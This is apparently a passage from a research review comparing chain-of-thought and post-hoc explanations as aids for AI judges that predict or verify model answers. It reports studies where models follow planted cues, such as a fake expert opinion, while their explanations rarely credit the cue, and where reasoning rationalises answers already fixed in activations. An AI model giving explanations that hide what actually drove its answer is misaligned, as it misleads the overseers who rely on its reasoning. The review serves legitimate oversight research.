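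The two prompts may also have produced different wrong answers. That problem affects all five comparisons, and a significance test would not remove it.

There is no good evidence here that CoT reasoning, which is written before the answer, moves a judge away from wrong answers more than a post-hoc explanation does. There is a weak case that post-hoc explanations do this better.

### Accuracy, and the willingness to guess

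Anchoring doesn't measure whether the new predictions are correct, so the accuracy figures matter more. Hong and Roth report that the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.302 with CoT explanations and 0.315 with post-hoc ones. For the stronger judge, they report gains of 0.149 and 0.156, but the 21 post-hoc gains in their table for that judge average 0.170, not 0.156.

These gains came mostly from the judge making predictions where it had previously abstained, rather than replacing wrong predictions with right ones. Averaged over all the weaker judge's conditions, the guess rate rose by 0.34 with CoT and 0.30 with post-hoc explanations, while accuracy among the guesses rose by only 0.03 and 0.02, respectively.

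With GPT-4's chains of thought and follow-ups, the weaker judge's overall accuracy rose from 0.476 to 0.807. If it had guessed more often but no more accurately, its overall accuracy would still have risen to 0.771, about nine-tenths of the actual gain.

If the weaker judge kept its earlier predictions when it saw the explanations, about 95% of its additional predictions were right, so the explanations must have given it some useful information. But scoring every abstention as an error exaggerates how much they helped, because a judge with no information could guess on a yes/no question and be right half the time. If each abstention counts as half a point, the weaker judge's score rises from 0.693 to 0.850, a gain of 0.157 rather than 0.331. The stronger judge's score rises from 0.776 to 0.850 on the same items, a gain of 0.074 rather than the reported 0.149.

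Gains in accuracy also did not closely match falls in anchoring. With GPT-4's chains of thought, the weaker judge's overall accuracy on Llama's follow-ups rose by 0.300, and its anchoring on wrong answers fell by 0.229. On presupposition flips, its accuracy rose by a similar amount, 0.307, but its anchoring fell by only 0.017, so the anchoring figures alone would make the explanations look useless there.

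The two kinds of explanation do not clearly differ in accuracy either. The reported advantage of post-hoc explanations with the weaker judge is 0.013, and it may come from errors in the table, which has more inconsistencies than the two noted earlier. Overall accuracy should equal the guess rate multiplied by the accuracy among guesses, but in nine of the weaker judge's 21 post-hoc conditions, the reported accuracy with explanations exceeds this product by about 0.10 to 0.30. In three of the 21 CoT conditions, it exceeds the product by 0.05 to 0.10. All twelve cases involve edited follow-ups.

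For the weaker judge, recalculating accuracy from the other two columns reverses the order, with an average gain of 0.283 with CoT and 0.247 with post-hoc explanations. It is impossible to know which column is wrong, so this does not show that CoT is better, but a reported difference of 0.013 is meaningless when the table contains discrepancies ten times that size. For the stronger judge, the same recalculation leaves the two kinds of explanation within 0.01 of each other for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

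Hong and Roth write that they "do not observe a clear advantage" for CoT, and suggest that a short, targeted justification already gives the judge enough information. That may be true of StrategyQA, where an answer often depends on one or two facts that either kind of explanation will mention. Hong and Roth later found a large advantage for CoT on a different dataset.

### Why the stronger judge gained less

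The stronger judge's accuracy gains were about half the weaker judge's. Hong and Roth attribute this to a lack of room for improvement, since the stronger judge already predicted the models fairly well without explanations. The results for GPT-4's answers to GPT-4's follow-ups fit this account. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy from 0.476 to 0.807 and the stronger judge's from 0.660 to 0.809. Much of the gap without explanations was a difference in willingness to guess.

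Their main example is contextualization, where the stronger judge's accuracy averaged 0.627 without explanations, against 0.405 for the weaker judge. Explanations then added almost nothing for the stronger judge. Lack of room for improvement is a fair explanation for GPT-4, whose answers the stronger judge already predicted with 80 to 82% accuracy, but not for Llama. In the post-hoc condition, without the explanation, the stronger judge guessed on 96% of the contextualized items and was right on only 30% of all items. With the explanation, it was right on 33%.

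The stronger judge was right on only about a third of Llama's contextualized items, which left plenty of room to improve but is also far worse than chance on yes/no questions. The weaker judge was right on 32% of its guesses in the same condition, so the judges probably didn't cause the low accuracy. A more likely cause is a fault in the recorded answers, such as follow-ups matched to the wrong items. If so, these items are weak evidence about explanations, and they lower the average that Hong and Roth use to argue that the stronger judge had no room to improve.

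A bad explanation may also hurt a stronger judge more. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested how well five judges, from the small model Gemma-3-12B to the much more capable Opus 4.8, could predict how two Qwen models would respond to altered inputs. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the judges. After further training, the models' explanations helped the weak judges but made the strong ones worse, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims about what would change the model's behaviour, and those claims were often wrong. Such claims can help a weak judge if they are right more often than its own guesses, but a strong judge that trusts them may give up a better prediction.

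## Which kind of explanation better helps a judge predict the model in other experiments?

On StrategyQA, Hong and Roth's judges predicted the models about equally well with chain-of-thought (CoT) and post-hoc explanations. In a second experiment later in 2026, they used questions about short passages, and CoT raised the judge's accuracy five to seven times as much as post-hoc explanations did. Most of that advantage probably came from facts about the passage, which the judge seems not to have had, and only a little from what the reasoning revealed about the model. Across the other prediction experiments, neither kind is consistently better.

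### An early tie

Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds in 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered and explained questions from StrategyQA and from Stanford Human Preference, a dataset where the task is to pick the better of two replies to a post. The same two models then wrote follow-up questions to suit each explanation. Three crowdworkers worked out the implied answer to each StrategyQA follow-up, and GPT-4 did so for the others. The measure was precision:

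precision = (follow-ups where the model gave the implied answer) / (follow-ups where the explanation implied an answer)

If an explanation implies an answer to six of ten follow-ups and the model gives five of those answers, precision is 5/6, or 83%. The other four follow-ups don't count because the explanation doesn't imply an answer to them. On StrategyQA, about 41% of follow-ups were excluded for this reason.

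On StrategyQA, GPT-3.5's precision was 77.3% with CoT and 76.8% with post-hoc explanations, while GPT-4's was 81.1% and 83.9%. On the preference dataset, CoT was ahead by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 points for GPT-4. Chen and colleagues report the averages the other way round in their text, with CoT slightly ahead on StrategyQA and slightly behind on preferences, but the two methods are roughly tied either way.

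The measure can detect a large difference. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly and made the models justify the answer they had rejected. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so most of the judges' inferences from these forced justifications were wrong.

It is less suited to detecting a modest difference in how much the explanations reveal, because a judge gets full credit for predictions it could have made without them. Each explanation also has its own follow-up questions, so one that helps only with easy questions can score as well as one that reveals something surprising.

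Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01, compared with 0.39 between raters), so we shouldn't expect one kind of explanation to support better predictions just because people find it more convincing.

### A large advantage for CoT on passages

Hong and Roth's second experiment used SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Some questions look answerable but are not. Hong and Roth made 1,204 pairs by randomly picking two questions about the same passage. A model answered each question with a phrase copied from the passage, or with "NA" if it found no answer, and explained its answer to the first. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then predicted the model's answer to the second.

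The models were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small open models with seven or eight billion parameters. The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, the judge's prediction exactly matched the model's answer with an explanation than without one. The explanations in the last three rows are template sentences that quote part of the passage, chosen by feature attribution or at random.

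| Text added for the judge | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoT explanation | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Random sentence | +4.5 | Not reported | Not reported |

Post-hoc explanations changed fewer of the judge's predictions than chains of thought did, and a smaller share of those changes were improvements. With Llama's chains of thought, 332 predictions went from wrong to right and 43 went from right to wrong. With its post-hoc explanations, 90 went from wrong to right and 51 went from right to wrong. Across the three models, 85 to 89% of the changes were improvements with chains of thought, compared with 60 to 66% with post-hoc explanations.

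A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, gained 17.9 points from Llama's chains of thought and 1.6 from its post-hoc explanations. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, and it isn't specific to one judge.

### What was the judge missing?

Hong and Roth say the judge sees the original input, which includes the passage. But the prompts they print contain only the two questions, the model's first answer and, in the second phase, the explanation.

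One of their examples suggests that the judge lacked the passage. The follow-up asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. According to the model's chain of thought, the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Without the explanation, the judge predicted 1890, which would be an odd guess if it had just read the passage. With the explanation, it correctly predicted "NA".

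If the judge did not have the passage, any text that repeats part of it could help, and the results in the table are consistent with this. The most influential sentence contains no reasoning by the model, yet it helped several times as much as a post-hoc explanation. A random sentence improved predictions about Llama slightly more than Llama's own post-hoc explanation did.

The prompts also encouraged the model to repeat more of the passage in its chain of thought than in its post-hoc explanation. The CoT prompt told it to cite evidence from the passage step by step, while the post-hoc prompt asked for one to three sentences on why the answer follows. In one printed example, the question is who patented a high-pressure engine in 1805. The post-hoc explanation restates that Arthur Woolf patented it in 1805. The chain of thought is almost the same but adds "not 1804", the year Woolf invented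 the method behind the engine. That could help with a follow-up question about the invention.

Length alone explains little. The chains of thought averaged 31 to 36 words and the post-hoc explanations 21 to 26, but the template with the most influential sentence was longer than either and helped less than the chains of thought. Hong and Roth mention that some explanations were empty or incomplete but don't say how many of each kind, so missing text may have lowered the post-hoc scores.

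Hong and Roth tested whether the gain was specific to the model by giving the judge one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another's answer. With Llama's reasoning, the judge gained 24.0 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when predicting Mistral and Qwen. The difference understates how well the reasoning transferred, because the judge also gained less from Mistral's and Qwen's own reasoning (18.4 and 22.3, or 20.3 on average). Llama's reasoning therefore provided about nine-tenths of the gain that theirs did. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task and a smaller part is specific to the model.

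They have some evidence that leaked passage facts don't fully explain the result. They trained a smaller "student" model to imitate each model's answers, this time with the passage available, and only CoT explanations consistently improved the imitation. But practice on worked reasoning may just have made the student a better reader, and better readers tend to agree with one another. Repeating the main experiment with the passage shown to the judge in both phases would be a more direct test.

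### Small changes to a case

In the experiment by Mayne and colleagues, the judge had all the information the model had been given, so an explanation could not help by filling in a missing document. Most of the questions briefly described a real record. For example, a model might predict whether a patient has heart disease from details such as age, chest pain and cholesterol. The follow-up was another record from the same dataset, differing in at most two features. The experiment used 7,000 such pairs from seven datasets, covering health, business and moral dilemmas.

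Mayne and colleagues tested eighteen models, from the small Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered questions and explained its answers. Five language models, four of them also among the eighteen, served as judges. Explanations raised the judges' average accuracy in predicting every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain, which is the share of the possible improvement achieved, was 11 to 37%.

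Normalising can change how the models rank. Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations raised the judges' accuracy from 72.0% to 79.5%, a gain of 7.5 points, and Claude Opus 4.5's raised it from 74.0% to 81.4%, a gain of 7.4 points. But the judges could have gained at most 28 points with Haiku and 26 with Opus, so Opus has the higher normalised gain, 28.4% against 26.8%.

Mayne and colleagues then replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain, averaged by family, was 30 to 36% with the model's own explanations and 28 to 33% with the substitutes. They interpret the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is statistically clear in all five families but small. The substitutes kept 88 to 95% of the gain, so most of the benefit, as with the passages, did not depend on which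 model wrote the text.

Two things could explain why another model's explanation helps a judge that already has all the facts. Models may weigh the features in similar ways, or an explanation may simply make the original answer look firmer. The judges were too quick to expect a change. On pairs where the model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a new one 17 to 39% of the time without the explanation, depending on the judge, and 12 to 20% of the time with it.

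In these cases, the explanations made judges more likely to repeat the original answer, and repeating it was correct. On StrategyQA, Hong and Roth had counted movement away from the original answer as the benefit.

This effect could account for most of the gain. Mayne and colleagues don't report how often the models kept their answers. If the models did so on two-thirds of the pairs, the drop in false predictions of a change would explain all or nearly all of the improvement for four of the five judges, and the explanations would have done little to help those judges recognise real changes. If the models kept their answers less often, more of the gain must have come from recognising real changes.

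Explanations also misled judges. Even with the explanation, all five judges were wrong in between 5.8% of cases (Gemini 3 Flash) and 15.1% (Qwen3-0.6B). In one such case, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing illegally. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that the car should not swerve into pedestrians. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

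Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", but a case could be counted even if no judge was right without the explanation. In some cases, the explanation may have failed to help rather than done harm. Harm is clearer on the moral dilemmas as a group, where all four Gemma models' explanations lowered the judges' accuracy. The average normalised gain on the dilemmas was 6%, compared with 43% on diabetes records.

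### Does the order matter when the task stays the same?

Mayne and colleagues randomized whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. Splitting the results by order would allow a comparison of CoT and post-hoc explanations with the same models, questions and judges, but they report only the combined results. They also tested different prompts, but these changed only the role the model played, such as a physician or a cardiologist, and made no clear difference.

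Even if the results were split by whether the explanation came before or after the answer, they would be hard to interpret for 14 of the 18 models. These are reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before the reply that the user reads. They may settle on an answer in that trace, before they write the explanation, even when the explanation comes before the answer in the reply.

For the six Qwen models, Mayne and colleagues could compare the trace with the explanation in the reply. Both helped judges, but the explanation helped more for every model. They suggest this is because the prompt asked for the important factors only in the explanation, and because judges may have had trouble finding those factors in the trace, which averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanation.

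This is the closest the experiment comes to comparing the two kinds of explanation directly, and the explanation in the reply helped the judge predict the model better than the reasoning trace written before it. But the explanation in the reply isn't purely post-hoc, because the model could draw on its trace when writing it. The result is therefore better evidence for summarising the reasoning than for skipping it.

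### Explaining odd behaviour and mistakes

*Would this change your answer?* set a harder task, based largely on prompts from real users. A model answered each prompt many times, and an investigating model looked for unexpected behaviour and edited the prompt to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma-3-27B said that a function called randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

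The judge reads the prompt, the response and a proposed edit, and decides whether the edit would change the frequency of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. The models' ordinary explanations did not help the judges. These explanations were post-hoc, meaning the model had to explain its behaviour after responding.

The researchers suggest that the tasks may explain why Mayne and colleagues found a benefit and this study did not. A model given a patient record can list the features in it, and at least one of them probably did affect the answer. To explain the mistake about randomNum, a model would have to identify the misleading parameter names as the cause, and a model that could do this might not have made the mistake. Many of the behaviours in this study are errors, so the lack of any benefit suggests that post-hoc explanations of wrong answers in particular may not help a judge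 predict the model.

Reasoning written beforehand may help a judge more. When the researchers ran the study on Qwen3-8B with its reasoning visible, a judge reading the transcript scored 0.87, compared with 0.81 in the version without reasoning. The score is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a false one. The researchers think the visible reasoning plausibly helped, but the two versions covered different behaviours, so the comparison is not controlled.

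Visible reasoning can also give the wrong cause. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, and it always included *Phineas and Ferb*. In its chain of thought, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. But the show was first on the list. When the investigator moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A judge who believed the reasoning would have expected the move to make no difference.

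### Training a model to write more predictive reasoning

Hase and Potts tried to make chains of thought more useful to a judge through training. The judge reads the model's reasoning on a question, then predicts the model's answer to an altered version of that question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites the reasoning until the judge gets it right, for up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful versions more likely and the failed ones less likely.

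This raised the judge's score by 35 points with planted cues like the professor's opinion, but raised accuracy by only 2 points with more general follow-ups, such as the same question with "most" changed to "least".

The difference makes sense because, when the alteration removes a cue, the judge only needs to know whether the cue affected the answer, and a single sentence in the reasoning can settle that. The rewriting instructions required the model to state the cue's influence explicitly. But no single sentence would prepare a judge for every possible follow-up. The improvement also failed to carry over from cues for an answer to cues against one.

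Training can make a chain of thought much more predictive, but mainly when the trainer knows in advance which influence the judge will need to be told about. *Would this change your answer?* is less encouraging about mistakes with unknown causes, because its trained explanations misled the stronger judges.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these results comes from what information the judge lacked. On StrategyQA, a capable judge already knows most of the relevant facts and mainly needs to learn the model's odd belief, which either kind of explanation usually includes. On SQuAD, the judge apparently needed the passage, and the chains of thought contained more of it than the post-hoc explanations did.

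The choice of follow-ups matters for the same reason. Chen and colleagues had follow-ups written to suit each explanation, so even a brief post-hoc justification was relevant. Hong and Roth paired their SQuAD questions at random, and a justification of one answer often has no bearing on the other question. In their experiment, post-hoc explanations left the correctness of 86 to 88% of predictions unchanged. In a test with one Qwen model, Mayne and colleagues also found that the normalised gain shrank as they allowed the follow-up to differ from the original in more features.

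Extra length helps only if the added words are relevant to the follow-up. The longer text helped the judge more on SQuAD, where it included more of the passage, but Qwen's shorter explanations helped more than its longer traces.

Stronger judges generally have less to gain. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, the two strongest judges were right 78 to 79% of the time without explanations and gained about 5 points from them. The other three started at 65 to 68% and gained 11 to 12 points. But a judge's strength can't explain the difference between the experiments, because GPT-5-mini was a judge in both. It gained 5 points from explanations of patient and employee records, where it had all the facts, and 18 to 24 points from CoT on SQuAD.

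### Predictions that start from a wrong answer

Hong and Roth don't report their SQuAD results separately for right and wrong starter answers. Anchoring would mean little there, since the two questions usually call for different phrases. They also told the judge to base its prediction on the model's answer "even if the starter answer is incomplete or incorrect", so a judge following that instruction would try to reproduce the model's mistakes rather than avoid them.

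Mayne and colleagues gave their judges a similar instruction. Their data would suit a study of wrong answers, because the models' average accuracy on the six datasets with known correct answers ranged from 39% to 68%, which left thousands of wrong answers. They split the gains by the model's stated confidence but not by correctness. Explanations raised the judges' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model claimed high confidence and by 4.5 points in the rare cases where it claimed low confidence. Yet high-confidence answers were correct less often (57%) than low-confidence ones (68%).

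An explanation can therefore help a judge predict what a model will do next even when the model's answer is wrong.

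## Does reasoning written before an answer actually decide the answer?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought (CoT) explanations support better predictions. This assumes that the model uses its reasoning to reach the answer. If the answer is fixed before the model writes its reasoning, there is little reason to expect a judge to learn more from the chain of thought than from a post-hoc explanation.

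Researchers mainly test whether reasoning decides the answer by altering the reasoning to see if the answer changes, or by looking for the answer in the model's internal state before the reasoning begins. The results depend largely on how hard the question is for the model. The reasoning often decides the answer on hard problems, but on easy ones the answer is often set before the reasoning begins.

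### Cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described two tests that later studies have adapted. It used a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant whose chains of thought averaged four sentences. In one question, 30% of an imaginary people called Huhulians own a TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to work out what share of all Huhulians own at least four TVs. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

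In the first test, the model had to answer with its reasoning cut off after each sentence in turn, and also with no reasoning at all. If it gave the same answer without the reasoning, it did not need the reasoning. In the second test, another model rewrote one sentence to contain a mistake, and the original model continued from there. When "24%" became "20%", the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not one of the options, so it chose 4.67%.

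The table gives results for four of the eight tasks. The two scores are roughly the share of answers that changed after a cut or a mistake in the reasoning, averaged over the positions where it occurred.

| Task | Score, cutting | Score, mistakes | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
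| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The full chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. LogiQA is unusual because the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so it must have spoiled almost as many right answers as it corrected.

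In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran a newer version of the mistake test on questions that the models had answered correctly. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. Gemma-2-9B then gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of mistake mattered much less than the difficulty of the problem. Changing a number or an operator led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the grade-school problems but 64.5% on harder arithmetic. When people checked a random sample, they attributed fewer wrong answers to the inserted mistake (24% on BIG-Bench Hard), but the order of the three datasets stayed the same.

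*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) identifies a weakness in these tests. Worked solutions usually end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and small models tend to copy it. Corrupting the last third of such solutions reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only the answer line, the same corruption reduced accuracy by 4 points. The copying almost disappeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

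A model's answer can also depend on uninformative reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) reports that models rewarded for doing well on the cutting test learned to write less informative chains of thought. Their answers became more like guesses, so they were more likely to change wherever the reasoning was cut off.

Often only part of a long reasoning trace decides the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced three reasoning models to answer after each sentence of their traces. The answer usually settled abruptly, often at a single sentence. Gemma-4-26B reached that point after 13–23% of the trace, depending on the task, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. The models often rechecked or questioned the answer after that point, but this hardly affected it. Since Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which reasoning had improved the output, their results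 don't show how often reasoning matters at all.

### Finding the answer before the reasoning starts

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for cases where a model's answer was already fixed before it wrote its reasoning. They tested five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four tasks with two answer options each: spotting anachronisms, solving short logic puzzles, judging whether social behaviour is acceptable, and judging whether sentences about sports are plausible.

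In one study, researchers replaced the reasoning behind correct answers first with an ellipsis, then with misleading reasoning. The ellipsis changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. On the anachronisms task, removing the reasoning changed 2–14% of answers, but misleading reasoning changed 52–78%. So a model may follow bad reasoning even when it needed none, and a test that inserts mistakes can overstate how much the model relied on its own reasoning.

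Next, they examined the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

1. Record the activations *x* at the last position before the reasoning begins.
2. Average them separately over training questions that the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and subtract: *w* = mean(yes) − mean(no).
3. For a new question, measure how closely *x* points in the direction of *w*. A higher score predicts "yes".

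Cox and colleagues report the probability that a question the model will answer "yes" scores higher than one it will answer "no", so 0.5 is chance. This probability was above 0.98 for every model on anachronisms and social behaviour, 0.81 to 0.96 on sports, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logic puzzles. They take the lower figures to mean that the models work out the logic puzzles while reasoning, and chain of thought raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on these puzzles from 65% to 90%. But the gain from chain of thought is only loosely related to how predictable the answers are. Averaged over the five models, it was about as large on sports (9 points) as on logic (10 points), although the sports answers were much easier to predict in advance.

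Being able to predict an answer doesn't show that the model has decided on it, because an easy question has a predictable answer however the model reaches it. Cox and colleagues therefore added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every position after the prompt, to push the model towards the wrong answer. This flipped more answers than an equally large push in a random direction.

The reasoning behind the flipped answers contained different kinds of errors. One model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer. Another wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In a sample of 200 flipped answers, a language model classed 47 as resting on false premises, 40 as not following from true premises, and 108 as having both faults.

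The push continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have changed some answers directly rather than through the reasoning. It also had almost no effect on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested.

Other reasoning models do sometimes appear to decide early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether two such models would use a software tool by looking at their activations before any reasoning. A similar push changed that decision in up to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, one model normally explained that it could not play music. After the push, it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100.

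The difficulty of the question also matters. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared how well they could predict the final answer of the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-R1 from its activations with how well another language model could infer it from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU, the activations revealed the final answer long before the text did. On harder graduate-level science questions, the activations and the text became more informative at about the same rate.

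### How an initial belief shapes the reasoning

A model can also lean towards an answer without having settled on it. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how such a leaning affects what the model writes. They took a model's initial belief to be the probabilities *P* it gives the *n* possible answers when it has to answer directly, and measured the strength of the belief by normalised entropy:

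*H* = −(1 / log *n*) Σ *P* log *P*

*H* is 0 if all the probability is on one answer and 1 if it is evenly spread, so a lower value means a stronger belief. For a yes/no question, a 95% probability of "no" gives about 0.29.

The main analysis used Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model's initial belief was strong, its reasoning was shorter, focused on explaining one answer, and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. The reasoning was also more likely to support the initial answer. Chain of thought rarely corrected the model when it was confidently wrong at first.

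To find where the errors arose, Wan and colleagues had four stronger language models vote on which answer the reasoning supported. As Mistral became more confidently wrong, its accuracy fell steadily, but its final answers still mostly matched the ones its reasoning supported. The reasoning already led to the wrong answer, so a judge would read a fairly coherent argument for it.

Strong beliefs also made models less likely to follow reasoning that contradicted them. When Mistral received another model's reasoning for a different answer, it switched to that answer 51% of the time if its own belief was strong and 83% if it was weak.

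The link between belief and reasoning could come from a false fact that affects both, rather than from confirmation bias. A model that has learned that hummingbirds weigh 0.1 g will confidently answer "no" when asked directly, and will also reach "no" by comparing the weights. The false fact produces both answers, so the reasoning need not be biased towards the first. In that case, a judge could still see from the reasoning exactly what went wrong.

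### How many wrong answers come before the reasoning?

In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) measured how often chain of thought changed a model's initial answer. On average, it did so 25% of the time for ordinary chat models, 24% for reasoning models and 65% for "distilled" models, which had learned from a stronger model's reasoning. One of the five datasets was StrategyQA, which Hong and Roth also used for their anchoring experiment.

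We can use the 25% figure to roughly estimate how many of a model's wrong answers on StrategyQA it would also have given without the reasoning. On a yes/no question, every change turns a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. If *c* is the share of answers that change and *g* is the gain in accuracy, the reasoning corrects (*c* + *g*)/2 of the answers and makes (*c* − *g*)/2 wrong.

In the tests by Wan and colleagues, Mistral was right on 59.4% of StrategyQA questions without chain of thought and 62.9% with it. If reasoning changed 25% of its answers, about 14% went from wrong to right and about 11% from right to wrong. About 26% were then wrong both times, which is roughly 70% of its wrong answers with chain of thought. The same calculation gives 66% for Llama3-8B and 73% for OLMo2-7B. These estimates combine different studies and models. The 25% is also an average that includes harder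 datasets, so reasoning may change fewer answers on StrategyQA. In that case, the model would have made a higher share of these errors without chain of thought too.

This could help explain why neither kind of explanation clearly did better in Hong and Roth's anchoring experiment. If the models had settled on most of their wrong answers before writing any reasoning, many of the chains of thought may have justified the same errors as the post-hoc explanations did. But nobody has tested this with the models in that experiment. And reasoning that leaves an answer unchanged may still have affected it, for instance if the model seriously considered the alternative before returning to its first answer.

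### Explaining an answer that came from a planted cue

A post-hoc explanation cannot have influenced the answer, but it could still describe what did. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested this by giving models a known reason to choose a wrong answer. The sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)" preceded each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, and X was always a wrong option. Each model also answered the questions without this sentence, because models sometimes choose X anyway.

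| Model | Increase in choosing X | Explanations that credited the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, was less susceptible, with an increase of about 30 points, and at most 1.8% of its explanations credited the cue. The 6.43% for Qwen3-8B overstates how often its explanations credited the cue when it followed the cue, because the rate was only 3.1% on those questions, compared with 16.7% on questions where it did not follow the cue.

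The prompt may have discouraged the models from mentioning the cue. It ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because", and explanations were limited to 48 tokens, about 35 words. But a careful search for missed mentions found only eight more, so the models rarely named the cue even in passing. Eftekharizadeh points out that an explanation can draw on a cue without naming it, and further tests on the models' activations did not settle whether these explanations did.

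The experiment did not include chains of thought, so it can't show that they would have disclosed the cue more often. Cox and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and others in which reasoning models acknowledged using a hint less than 20% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that chains of thought from some distilled models steadily raised the probability of a planted answer without acknowledging the cue's influence. That reasoning influenced the answer, but a judge who read it would not have learned why the model preferred that answer.

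### What this means for wrong answers

If reasoning produced an error, the error should usually be in the text, where a judge can use it, like the 0.1 g in the hummingbird example. But if the model had already settled on the wrong answer, it can give any reasons that fit, and those reasons may hide where the error came from. This can happen whether the model writes the reasons before or after the answer.

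If an explanation omits a planted cue, a predictor has no reason to expect a different answer once the cue is removed. A verifier may find the argument plausible and see no sign that the answer came from something else.

These conclusions about judges are inferences from how models produce answers, because none of these studies measured whether judges moved away from wrong answers. Most of the tests also began with correct answers, and the wrong ones that Cox and colleagues examined were artificial. The closest evidence on natural errors comes from *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), which studied solutions to maths problems. After one step of reasoning, a small model's activations predicted whether a solution would turn out wrong with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. A simple classifier that saw only the words of that step scored 0.59.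 But the classifier could not do the maths, and a judge who can check the calculation might find more signs of error in the same text.

A direct test would take a model's natural mistakes and remove the reasoning to see which mistakes remain. Judges would then read the original explanations. If the inference is right, chains of thought should help judges more than post-hoc explanations do on the mistakes that disappear without the reasoning, and about equally on those that remain.

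## Do explanations help a judge reject a wrong answer?

Explanations usually make machine judges accept more wrong answers, and chain-of-thought (CoT) and post-hoc explanations do so to about the same extent. Even a false explanation can help a judge predict a model's next answer, because it can show what the model believes, but to accept or reject an answer, the judge needs to know whether it is true.

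### One answer, several explanations

Cai and colleagues' JUPE benchmark is the most direct test. Its questions concern medical images, charts, and pictures that can lead models to describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini reasoned about 180 of these questions in 80 to 100 words each, and answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly. It also wrote a post-hoc justification of the same length for each answer.

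The judges were 14 models that can read images, from Qwen3-VL-2B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each saw the image, the question and the answer, with either one explanation or none. "Definitely incorrect" and "probably incorrect" both counted as rejections. The chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations supported the same answer, which may not have been the case in Hong and Roth's first experiment.

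Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. That rate fell by 12.7 percentage points with post-hoc explanations and by 13.8 with CoT, a difference of about one answer in 96. Seven judges rejected fewer wrong answers with CoT than with post-hoc explanations, five rejected more, and two rejected the same number.

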